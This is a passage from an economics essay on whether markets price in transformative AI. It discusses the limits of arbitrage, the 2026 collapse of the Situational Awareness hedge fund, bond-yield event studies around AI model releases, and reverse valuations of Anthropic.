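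A common reply is that traders who bet on a catastrophe can't spend their profits if it kills them. This is true of sudden extinction, but Cowen's supporters point out that a catastrophe need not be sudden or total. Share prices might crash after an early accident or a war over AI, when money could still buy safety or pay for efforts to prevent something worse.

Another reply is that nobody knows when a crash will start, and insurance against it is expensive to keep up. Suppose shares return 10% in a year without a crash and cash earns 4%. Someone who shorts $100 of shares and keeps the proceeds in cash loses $6 in that year. If the market halves instead, they gain $54. The bet breaks even on average only if the yearly chance of a crash is at least 10%. If they value a dollar after a crash four times as much as a dollar without one, a yearly chance of 2.7% is enough. That is still high for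 someone who thinks a crash will probably come in the next 20 years but can't say when.

Put options, which pay out if a price falls below an agreed level, would limit the possible loss. But most expire within two or three years, so a worried investor would have to keep buying new ones. Funds that bet on larger price swings have a similar problem because they can lose most of their value over a few calm years.

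The strongest objection to Cowen's inference is that many of the people he addresses expect shares to rise first. They fear AI because they think it will be so profitable that companies will race to build it without enough care. On that view, the sensible trade before a catastrophe is to buy AI shares, and the absence of short positions is little evidence of how worried anyone is. Cowen's challenge is stronger against people who predict a long period of visible harm before any final disaster, because share prices would have time to fall and short sellers would have time to spend their gains.

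### Surviving the wait

A trader can make the right trade and still run out of money before the price moves. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, 1990) gives one reason. Noise traders trade on beliefs unrelated to what an asset will pay. In the paper's model, two assets pay exactly the same certain dividend, so they should have the same price. But noise traders' opinions of one asset can change, and this alone makes it risky to own.

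Suppose each asset is worth $100 and noise traders' pessimism has pushed the price of one down to $90. An informed trader knows it is underpriced, but buying it is risky if the trader might have to sell within a year, because by then deeper pessimism might have pushed the price down to $70. This danger, that a wrong price will get worse before it is corrected, is called noise-trader risk. Because of it, informed traders buy some of the asset but not enough to bring its price back to $100. Friedman had expected noise traders to lose their money, but in this model they can earn more than informed traders. If they are optimistic on average, they own more of the risky asset and so collect more of the extra return it offers for the risk they create.

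Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described a second problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). The people who know most about a mispriced asset usually trade with other people's money. Their clients can't check the reasoning behind a trade, so they judge the trader by results and withdraw money after losses. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for all the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price.

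In one example of their model, an asset is worth $100 million, but pessimists have pushed its price down to $70 million. Informed traders manage $20 million and spend it all on the asset, which raises the price to $90 million. The pessimists then become gloomier, and without the informed traders the price would now be $60 million. If the traders still had their $20 million, they could hold the price at $80 million. But they have lost money, and the price now depends on how their clients respond.

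| Clients' reaction to each dollar lost | Money the traders have left | Price of the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw another $0.20 | $16.4 million | $76.4 million |
| Withdraw another $2 | Nothing | $60 million |

In the second case, the clients withdraw all their remaining money when the asset is cheapest and the expected profit from holding it is 67%. Informed traders therefore do the least to correct a price when it is furthest from the asset's true value. Borrowing makes this worse, because banks can demand their money back faster than most clients can.

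### The Situational Awareness fund

Something very similar happened in July 2026 to a hedge fund betting on rapid AI progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay in 2024 predicting that AI would transform the world sooner than most people expected. He then started a fund with the same name as the essay, Situational Awareness. Fortune (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the essay made a case that the world hadn't come close to "pricing in" what AI would do. Most public information about the fund's troubles comes from letters to its investors and from unnamed sources, so some details are uncertain.

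The fund bought shares in companies that make memory chips and run data centres, and shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to destroy. By June 2026 it was up 1,000% in two years, according to The Free Press (2026). *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a report that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own capital.

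Borrowing to buy shares is dangerous because a fall in their price can force a fund to sell. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own money borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund still owes $200 but has only $70 of its own money left. It now holds nearly four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital. To return to its original ratio of three to one, it must sell $60 of shares, more than a fifth of its holdings, in a falling market. Banks enforce limits on borrowing through margin calls, which are demands for more collateral.

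In the second half of July, the AI shares that the fund owned fell by about 30%, while the software shares it had shorted rose by a similar amount. According to Roytburg's article, rival traders then worked out what the fund owned and shorted those holdings, expecting that the fund would have to sell. Banks made margin calls, and the fund's sales to meet them pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run. He tried to sell $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic, which was still private, but the deal fell through. Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, Ken Griffin's much larger hedge fund Citadel bought most of the fund's publicly traded shares at more than 10% below their market value, and Aschenbrenner used the money to repay the banks.

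The fund lost 67% in July and had about $10 billion left. Reports disagree on its earlier size. Roytburg gives a peak of $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports more than $20 billion under management before the crisis. A 67% loss that left $10 billion would imply about $30 billion at the start of July. The fund would have lost more if all of it had been borrowing at the reported rate, because a 30% fall would then have wiped it out. Its private holdings probably limited the loss.

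Prices recovered once the fund no longer had to sell. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) describes a substantial rally after news of Citadel's purchase. That news contained no information about demand for chips or data centres, so the rally suggests that forced selling had pushed prices too low. Many of the shares had recovered by the start of August, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Citadel steps in to rescue AI-focused hedge fund after massive losses* (2026). Citadel later made a profit selling what it had bought, according to Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026).

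Other informed traders also reduced their positions. Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion in July, partly on that investment and partly on Asian shares. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the firm then closed a significant part of its positions in the areas where it had lost money. Shleifer and Vishny attributed such cuts to nervous clients, but Jane Street trades mainly with its own money, so losses can lead traders to cut positions even without pressure from clients.

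The episode is good evidence that a trader can be forced to sell shares at what he believes is the worst possible moment, and that the sales themselves can move prices. It is weaker evidence that markets leave errors uncorrected, because Citadel had the money to buy when Situational Awareness couldn't, and the worst of the error seems to have lasted only days. But a mistake about the chance of a singularity could last for years, and a firm that stepped in to correct it would face the same long wait as the trader it replaced.

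We also can't tell from the episode whether AI shares were too cheap before the crash. The fund might have been wrong about what they were worth, as many investors who worried about spending on data centres believed. Its bet was mostly about which companies would gain from AI over the next few years, so its profits and losses didn't test what shares would be worth after a singularity.

Much of the damage came from the size of the bet rather than the idea behind it. The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness told The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly", referring to the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that makes a gambler's wealth grow fastest in the long run if the gambler has the odds right. In the worked example, which has a 10% chance of a 57-fold gain and a 90% chance of a 14% loss, the formula gives a bet of about 68% of one's wealth. Most advisers would call that reckless, but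 it requires no borrowing. A believer who bought Anthropic shares using only savings could have held them through every fall in price, but would have moved the price less than a fund that borrowed.

The official account may still change. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) report in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has demanded information from large banks about the fund's trading. The inquiry doesn't mean that anyone broke the rules.

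### Whether being right brings more money

For most of its short life, Situational Awareness supported the last part of the efficiency argument. It made large profits, investors noticed, and it grew from $1.5 billion in October 2025 to at least $20 billion by the following summer. The reported returns imply that, even after the crash, people who had invested from the start had about five times their original money at the end of July. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that the fund was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. That figure leaves out a further fall in AI shares in October, before which the fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options.

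The fund's power to move prices has nevertheless shrunk. JPMorgan withdrew its lending after the crisis. In a letter of 24 November, Aschenbrenner told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, but the fund has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and, for now, closed to new money (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He has discussed borrowing again and may raise more capital in 2027. A cautious manager also avoids putting too much in one company, even when its shares look cheap. Aschenbrenner said that the fund might reduce its holding in Anthropic, although he thought the shares were attractive at the offer price.

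Clients learn which traders to trust from repeated bets that pay off or fail. They can judge forecasts of chip sales this way because companies publish their results every three months. A singularity would happen at most once, and until it did, clients would have no way to tell a trader who was early from one who was wrong. In the meantime, the traders who gained the most money would be those who predicted sales well. They wouldn't necessarily know more than anyone else about the risk of extinction, or about whether shareholders would keep the profits of a singularity.

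Some critics of the interest-rate argument even doubt that traders have any view about transformative AI. They argue that if nobody who controls much money has thought about it, prices can't reflect it. That premise was easier to believe in January 2023 than it is now. Anthropic's prospectus raises the possibility of catastrophe, and Aschenbrenner built one of the best-known hedge funds in the world, Situational Awareness, on the expectation of superintelligence. Investors with such views may still control too little money to set prices. If Situational Awareness had put its entire $10 billion into Anthropic at the first day's closing price, it would have owned about a tenth of the shares in the offering and less than 1% of the company.

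## How markets have moved on AI news

If traders have views about transformative AI, prices should move when they learn something new about it. Economists look for this with event studies, which measure price changes in a short window around a piece of news. A company's ordinary value V rarely changes much from one day to the next, so a sudden jump in price is easier to explain than the level of the price.

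### How an event study works

An economist lists the dates on which a certain kind of news arrived. For each date, they measure how much the price changed over a window around it and subtract the change they would have expected without the news. If a share rises by 5% while similar shares rise by 2%, they attribute the other 3 percentage points to the news. They average over many dates so that the effects of unrelated news largely cancel out, though this fails if the unrelated news tends to arrive at the same times as the news they are studying.

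The method detects only the part of the news that investors did not expect. Suppose a company will be worth $110 billion if its next AI model is good and $90 billion if it is poor, and investors think a good model has an 80% chance. The company is then worth $106 billion before the release, so a good model adds $4 billion and a poor one removes $16 billion. If investors had been certain that the model would be good, a good one would not have moved the price. A small reaction to an impressive model can therefore mean that investors think AI matters little, or that they expected the model to be good.

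The length of the window also matters. A short window keeps out unrelated news but misses leaks and slow reactions. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Commentators blamed the release for a big fall in Nvidia's shares, but the fall came a week later, as Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, so a three-day window would have missed it.

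### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to US government bonds. A share price can move because investors expect different payouts or because they change how much they value future money. A government bond pays a fixed sum, so its price mostly reflects how investors value future money. Transformative AI should change that valuation even for assets unconnected to AI.

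The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. They chose these four companies because the companies' models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. They studied ordinary Treasury bonds that mature in one to 30 years and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) that mature in two to 20 years. They looked at the period from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, or from 30 before to 30 after.

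Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%. Yields typically began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain this, since outsiders sometimes see models early. The evaluation group METR received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

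Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many windows overlapped. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the releases whose windows include that day. This assumes that the effects of different releases add up.

With so few releases, an average fall in yields could easily be a coincidence. To check this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often the random dates produced a change as extreme as the real one. In another test, they kept the real dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for one laboratory's release prompting another's, but they had to leave out releases after early July 2025 to run it.

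They also needed to know whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI progress. They used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The forecasts were for when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier ("faster") around the time of 17 releases and later ("slower") around the time of the other 13.

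The table gives p-values, each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values are adjusted for testing many bonds at once, which makes a false positive more likely.

| Test | Trading days on each side | All releases | "Faster" releases | "Slower" releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 15 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| Random dates | 30 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
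| Shifted yields | 15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Shifted yields | 30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter windows and weak for the longer ones, which include more unrelated news. Yields on 10-year TIPS also tended to fall most around the releases that shifted the Metaculus forecast to an earlier date by the most. The rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.61 in the shorter window and 0.22 in the longer one, and the latter could easily be due to chance.

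Yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "slower" releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose slightly even around the "slower" releases, by 0.5 percentage points versus 1.3 around the "faster" ones. However, this probability was almost always above 95% from autumn 2023, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the earliest releases.

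Some other event might have lowered yields at the same time as a release. For example, GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any one, two or three dates did not change the direction of the result for "faster" releases, though leaving out some combinations made it statistically insignificant. The fall at long maturities also remained significant with controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when the random dates were drawn only from days with central bank meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

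Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price clearly responded, but an effect on Nvidia would be hard to detect. If Nvidia's annual volatility is 50%, its price typically moves by about 24% over 60 trading days for unrelated reasons. Even the average of 30 separate windows would typically be off by more than 4%, and the error would be larger here because the windows overlap.

### How the study changed

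The September 2025 version measured the median change in yields around 15 releases in 2023 and 2024, and included DeepSeek as a fifth laboratory. Andrews and Farboodi left out 2025 because new tariffs and other policy changes might have affected bonds that year. The 2026 version adds 2025, which doubles the number of dates but brings in those possible effects. It also uses Metaculus forecasts, which were only background in the earlier version, to separate good news from bad.

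Andrews and Farboodi changed their interpretation more than their main finding. In 2025 they relied on a model in which everyone can insure against every risk, so bond prices reflect the prospects of the whole economy. In that model, each release lowered either expected growth or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or a post-scarcity economy. With a curvature (γ) of 2, the drop was about 0.10 percentage points a year for growth or 0.21 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. The 2026 figures are about half as large, at 0.05 and 0.10 points. Andrews and Farboodi now treat this model as one of several possible explanations.

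They had good reason to be less confident in it. If 30 releases each lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, together they lowered it by 2.9 points. Unless other news raised that chance between releases, investors must have initially put it at 2.9% a year or more, which amounts to at least a 59% chance over 30 years. Few people believe that investors in government bonds thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, was that likely in 2022.

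### Rival explanations

Under the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should have raised yields rather than lowered them. The table lists the main explanations, with a prediction that distinguishes each from the others.

| Why yields might fall | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Forecasts of long-run growth fall across the economy |
| Investors are less certain about growth | Interest rates for distant years fall more than those for nearer years |
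| Extreme outcomes seem less likely | All assets that pay on the same date rise in price by the same proportion |
| AI takes income from the people who buy bonds | Bond buyers expect to consume less while the economy grows faster |
| AI enriches people who save a lot | AI shares rise on the same dates, and wealthy households save more |
| AI makes government debt safer | Insurance against a US default becomes cheaper, and Treasury yields fall relative to those on other safe bonds |

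Greater uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall in interest rates. Uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time, so it should have the largest effect on rates for the most distant years. But Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell by a similar amount for every year beyond the tenth. This conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that investors' beliefs about growth follow a bell curve.

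A lower chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of nine years or more outperformed TIPS of the same maturity. The difference is only marginally statistically significant, and it could reflect lower expected inflation.

Slower expected growth is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus forecasts, because yields fell most clearly when forecasters thought AI was progressing faster. Investors would have to believe that better AI means slower consumption growth. That might make sense if they expected AI to reduce most people's incomes, but then the effect on yields would depend on who buys the bonds.

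In Maresca's model, people who depend on wages buy safe bonds because they expect AI to make them poorer. The economist Ricardo Caballero proposed a different mechanism. An AI boom raises the value of shares that rich households own. Because these households save more of their gains than others do, total savings grow and interest rates fall. His account doesn't require anyone to become poorer, but it does require share prices to rise. The lack of any clear rise in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around the releases counts slightly against his account, but the share data are too noisy to rule it out.

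### AI as a backer of government debt

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) explains the fall in yields through the government's budget. The government repays its debt with the tax revenue left over after spending. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises by a slightly larger percentage than the economy does, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending rises much less, because most of it depends on how many people are old or on what Congress decides. If AI raises growth, the government is more likely to repay its debts without resorting to high inflation, so its bonds become more valuable.

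They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. If investors fully accounted for this, Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points. Yields on 10-year Treasuries fell by 0.09 points over fifteen-day windows around 17 AI releases. If the relationship is proportional, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points per release to produce that fall. A fall in yields is thus consistent with slightly higher growth in this account and with lower growth in the 2025 model.

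Their estimate accounts for faster growth raising real interest rates, which roughly halves the gain. It also assumes that Congress keeps most of the extra revenue. But after the surpluses of the late 1990s, Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, and the surpluses disappeared within a couple of years.

Andrews and Farboodi tested two of the predictions. Investors can insure against a US government default through contracts called credit default swaps, whose price should fall if the debt becomes safer. The price of five-year insurance showed no strong pattern around the releases, although five-year bond yields fell. If only government debt had become safer, companies' borrowing costs should have risen relative to the government's. The gap instead shrank slightly around "faster" releases, which could be chance. AI news might have made companies safer borrowers too, so this result does not refute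 the explanation.

Kung and Paron also expect good news about AI to lower inflation forecasts, since higher productivity makes goods cheaper. After "faster" releases, the forecasts implied by bond prices fell at the longest maturities, but the fall was only marginally significant. At short maturities, the forecasts rose if anything. Their account probably explains at most part of the fall in yields. It also seems to fit modest growth better than a singularity, because a bond becomes safer only if the government that issued it keeps collecting taxes and paying its debts.

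### Open and closed models

Most of the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren repeated the study with 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. The open-weight models came mainly from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

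Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. The table shows the change in 30-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it. Each range covers the estimates from different versions of the regression.

| Type of release | Ordinary Treasury bonds | Inflation-protected bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Fell 0.13 to 0.18 points | Fell 0.07 to 0.10 points |
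| Open | Rose 0.11 to 0.15 points | Rose 0.07 to 0.09 points |
| Difference | 0.27 to 0.30 points | 0.15 to 0.18 points |

When Björkegren combined all the releases, the average effect was close to zero. The fall around closed releases and the difference between open and closed releases persisted in most of the checks, but the rise around open releases was often hard to distinguish from chance.

Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and more of them are Chinese. Björkegren therefore divided the releases by the model's quality, its distance from the best model available and, for open models, its country of origin, but none of these explained the pattern. Dividing them by the change in the Metaculus forecast made no meaningful difference either. That last result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 finding, though they used a different sample. When they added 14 releases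 from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around "faster" releases, but the evidence was weaker.

The technology alone does not easily explain a difference between open and closed models, since both types work in much the same way. If AI makes government debt safer by raising growth, for example, a good open model should lower yields too. The pattern is easier to explain if investors care about who gains. Profits from a closed model go largely to the owners of a few companies, who might save most of them. An open model lets many firms build their own AI systems, and they may borrow to do so, which would raise interest rates. Björkegren mentions extra demand for credit as a possibility but does not claim to have shown it. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since there were only about two dozen releases of each type, some of them close together.

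### Huang's declaration of AGI

On Sunday 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. When the US stock market reopened on Tuesday, Nvidia's shares fell 2%. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%, and shares in the Japanese investment group SoftBank rose 2%.

Nvidia's 2% fall was an ordinary day's movement, since a share with a volatility of 40% a year would typically move by about 2.5% a day. The fall therefore may not reflect either of the two simple readings Roytburg gives, that investors didn't believe Huang or that AGI was already in the price. Investors did have reason to discount Huang's post, since he sells the chips on which Astra was trained and had declared AGI at least once before. In March, the shares had fallen by 0.3% after a similar statement.

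CoreWeave's rise was larger than an ordinary day's movement, but it probably had more to do with OpenAI than with AGI. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year. CoreWeave had fallen earlier because investors worried about its debt. A healthier OpenAI would be more likely to pay its bills, and CoreWeave's debt magnifies the effect on its shareholders. On this reading, investors were judging which AI companies would win, which would matter to them even if they never considered a singularity.

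### The week of the Riemann hypothesis

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The Nasdaq composite index fell 5.3% that day, erasing its gains for the year. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). From these facts alone, a reader might conclude that the proof had frightened investors.

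The timing makes this unlikely. Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described heavy losses in shares linked to data centres on 5 November, two weeks before the proof. The S&P 500 had already fallen on each of the six trading days before the 20th. That morning Nvidia was down 3.7%, which EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) linked to Huang's departure as chief executive. That article appeared shortly after 11 a.m. in New York, about an hour before EconoTimes published *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026).

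Investors had several other reasons to sell. Troise and Veiga mention doubts about heavy spending on AI and midterm election wins by candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction. Associated Press' *AI rout continues as market exuberance fades* (2026) adds expected tariffs and higher interest rates, which make borrowing for new data centres more expensive.

Such pairings can be misleading, as the following Monday shows. On Sunday Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the proof by writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself. His post reportedly had more than 8 million views in half a day (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). On Monday US shares had their best day since April 2025. Nvidia had reinstated Huang that morning, which is a much more plausible reason for the rally than Wang's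 warning.

The size of the fall also depends on the end date. Closing prices in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026) imply that the S&P 500 lost 8.6% in the week to 20 November, but only 3.5% over the two weeks to 27 November. The Nasdaq lost 4% over those two weeks.

Even an episode with no obvious competing news would be weak evidence. Suppose news of this kind raises the Nasdaq by 1% on average, and other news typically moves it by 2% a day in a turbulent month. The index would still fall on about three in ten days with such news. An economist would need about 16 of these days before the average effect was twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance is likely to have shifted an average.

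Commentators also tend to pick episodes after seeing the market move, which makes coincidences look meaningful. Andrews and Farboodi reduced this risk by choosing their dates with a rule that didn't depend on market moves.

### Whether markets respond, and whether they respond correctly

The bond studies provide moderate evidence that investors treat some AI releases as news about the whole economy. News that affected only AI companies' profits would be unlikely to move 20-year government bond yields. The best evidence that AI caused these movements is their link with the Metaculus forecasts, but that evidence is weaker because Björkegren did not find the same link.

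None of this shows that investors were thinking about a singularity. If Kung and Paron are right, a tiny increase in expected growth would explain the fall in yields, and an ordinary useful technology could cause such an increase. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they define "transformative" to include any large and lasting effect on living standards, even one much less dramatic than a singularity.

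Event studies are even weaker evidence about whether prices are correct, because they measure changes in price rather than its level. In the worked example, with full capture and m = 1, suppose the evidence justifies a 20% chance of a singularity but investors believe 2%. A new AI model raises both figures by a tenth, to 22% and 2.2%. The company's market value should rise by 9.3%, but it rises by 5.7%. An observer would see a sensible reaction to good news, even though the company was priced at only about a sixth of what it should have been.

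The observer could detect such an error from the reaction alone only by knowing how much the model should have changed investors' beliefs and how those beliefs should affect the price. For bonds, economists don't even agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields. The fall in yields lasted for at least six weeks, which is weak evidence against a brief overreaction. Because of the peso problem, later returns won't soon show whether there was an error either.

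## Reading how much is already in the price

An observer can estimate how much investors were already paying for the chance of a singularity before any news arrived by working backwards from the price to the beliefs that would justify it.

### The revenue that would justify the price

A reverse valuation estimates how much revenue a company would need to justify its price without a singularity. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, sets out the method in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (slides, August 2026). He applied it to Anthropic, which was then rumoured to be going public at a valuation of $2 trillion. He assumed that investors require a 10% annual return and that the company would eventually keep 30% of its revenue as operating profit after tax.

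At 10% a year, $2 trillion has to grow to about $5.2 trillion in ten years, if the company pays out nothing in the meantime. Damodaran's answer implies that the mature company would be worth about 14.4 times its yearly profit, so it would need a profit of $360 billion. At a 30% margin, that takes revenue of $1.2 trillion. If the AI market needs 15 years to mature, the figure is close to $2 trillion, because investors want a return for the extra five years of waiting. In general,

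revenue needed = price × (1 + required return)^years ÷ (profit multiple × margin)

Other analysts get different answers by changing the inputs. The broker Webull reports a calculation by Chan Ahn, who values the mature company at 25 times its yearly free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment). The data company PitchBook (2026) studied private investors' $965 billion valuation of Anthropic from earlier in the year.

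| Calculation | Value to justify | Main assumptions | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $2 trillion | 10% return, 30% margin | $1.2 trillion in 10 years, or $2 trillion in 15 |
| Ahn, in Webull | $2 trillion | 10% return, 25% margin | $725 billion by 2036 |
| Ahn, in Webull | $2 trillion | 13% return, 25% margin | $950 billion by 2036 |
| PitchBook | $965 billion | 40% to 50% gross margin | $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 |

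Under Damodaran's assumptions, the first-day price of $1.75 trillion requires annual revenue of about $1.05 trillion in ten years. Anthropic took in about $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $68 billion, so its revenue would have to grow by about 32% a year for a decade. That would be extraordinary growth for a company of this size, but far slower than Anthropic's recent growth.

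Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show how much a buyer's return depends on next year's revenue alone. They assume that the buyer pays $2 trillion for the company and that, after next year, revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. Anthropic's short history is consistent with revenue next year of either $82 billion or $193 billion. At $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a Treasury bond would pay. At $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

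Some investors use a shorter method, applying a multiple to 2028 revenue, which Anthropic expects to be $190 billion to $200 billion, according to a report carried by Euronext. A calculator by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, in *Etzioni on AI* (2026), also starts from 2028 revenue, but the user then enters a profit margin and a multiple of profit. With revenue of $195 billion and a 25% margin, the first-day price is about 36 times 2028 profit. Nobody would pay that multiple without expecting fast growth after 2028, so the most important belief, how fast the company will grow after that year, is included in the multiple rather than stated separately.

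Damodaran also did this calculation for all AI product and service companies together. He valued them at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low, and assumed a 20% margin, so they would need revenue of $5 trillion in ten years. Checking the total is useful because investors can find each company's target believable even when the targets add up to more than customers will spend.

### Two professors on Anthropic's value

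A forward valuation, the usual kind, derives a price from forecasts. Damodaran published one in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus. His inputs and result appear in a Chinese-language news report, 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). He expects revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%. He assumes that each extra $3 of yearly revenue requires $1 of investment, and he discounts future cash flows at 9.74% a year. He arrives at a value of $1.48 trillion, within 2% of the company's value at the offer price three weeks later.

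The assumed margin would be hard to achieve. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was −3%, or 15% after adjustments such as excluding pay in shares. Damodaran was encouraged that computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. By Sacra's estimate, they rose again to 58% in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought expensive short-term computing power.

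Damodaran compared the exercise to using a kindergarten report card to decide how much to save for a child's university education. His forecasts of revenue in 2036 range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. If the company's value were proportional to revenue, it would range from about $0.3 trillion to $2.2 trillion.

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, rejects the whole exercise in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026). He accepts that analysts can forecast the cash flows of a mature electricity utility, but Anthropic's main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago, and the leader in its industry can change within months. He argues that in such cases the inputs "usually matter far more than the mathematics" and that nobody has the evidence to give them meaningful probabilities.

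His reasons concern profits more than technology. AI companies have to keep buying equipment that soon becomes obsolete, from suppliers with a lot of market power. The AI companies' own products are also close substitutes. In March 2026 only 22 points separated the top four developers on the Arena leaderboard, so users would prefer the best developer's answer to the fourth-best's only about 53% of the time. Anthropic even lets customers export what Claude has learned about them to a competitor.

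Phalippou says he values Anthropic at under $1 billion, which is probably a provocation, since the company holds more than $100 billion in cash. He also works backward from a value of $1.4 trillion, which at 25 times earnings requires a profit of $56 billion and, at a 20% margin, revenue of $280 billion. These figures are too low if the profit is ten years away, because they leave out the return investors want while they wait. With a return of 10% a year, the company would need a profit of about $145 billion and revenue of about $726 billion.

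Phalippou's objection to forward valuations is persuasive, because a forecast in which revenue could be anywhere from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion is weak evidence that $1.48 trillion is the right value. The objection is weaker against a reverse valuation, which doesn't estimate how likely the required revenue is. The reverse valuation shows only that buyers at the first-day price were paying for roughly $1 trillion of yearly revenue, or for something else they considered as valuable.

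### From the remainder to a probability

The second step is to subtract the ordinary value, V, from the price. With V at $1.5 trillion, $250 billion of the first-day price remains, which is the most an observer can attribute to hope of a singularity. Some of it might have other causes, such as purchases by index funds or the difficulty of selling short. This limit assumes that fear of catastrophe isn't lowering the price. If investors saw a 10% chance of extinction, they would pay only $1.35 trillion for the ordinary business, and the remainder would be $400 billion.

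Dividing the remainder by mX − V gives the implied probability. The table shows the results for the worked example. In every row, the price is $1.75 trillion and the company creates $100 trillion of wealth. The last column shows the highest possible probability, which would apply if the ordinary business were worth nothing.

| Implied probability | Capture share | State weight (m) | What the payout is worth to investors (mX) | Implied probability if V = 0 |
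|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 100% | 4 | $400 trillion | 0.4% |
| 0.25% | 100% | 1 | $100 trillion | 1.75% |
| 1.4% | 20% | 1 | $20 trillion | 8.75% |
| 2.9% | 100% | 0.1 | $10 trillion | 17.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.1 | $2 trillion | 87.5% |

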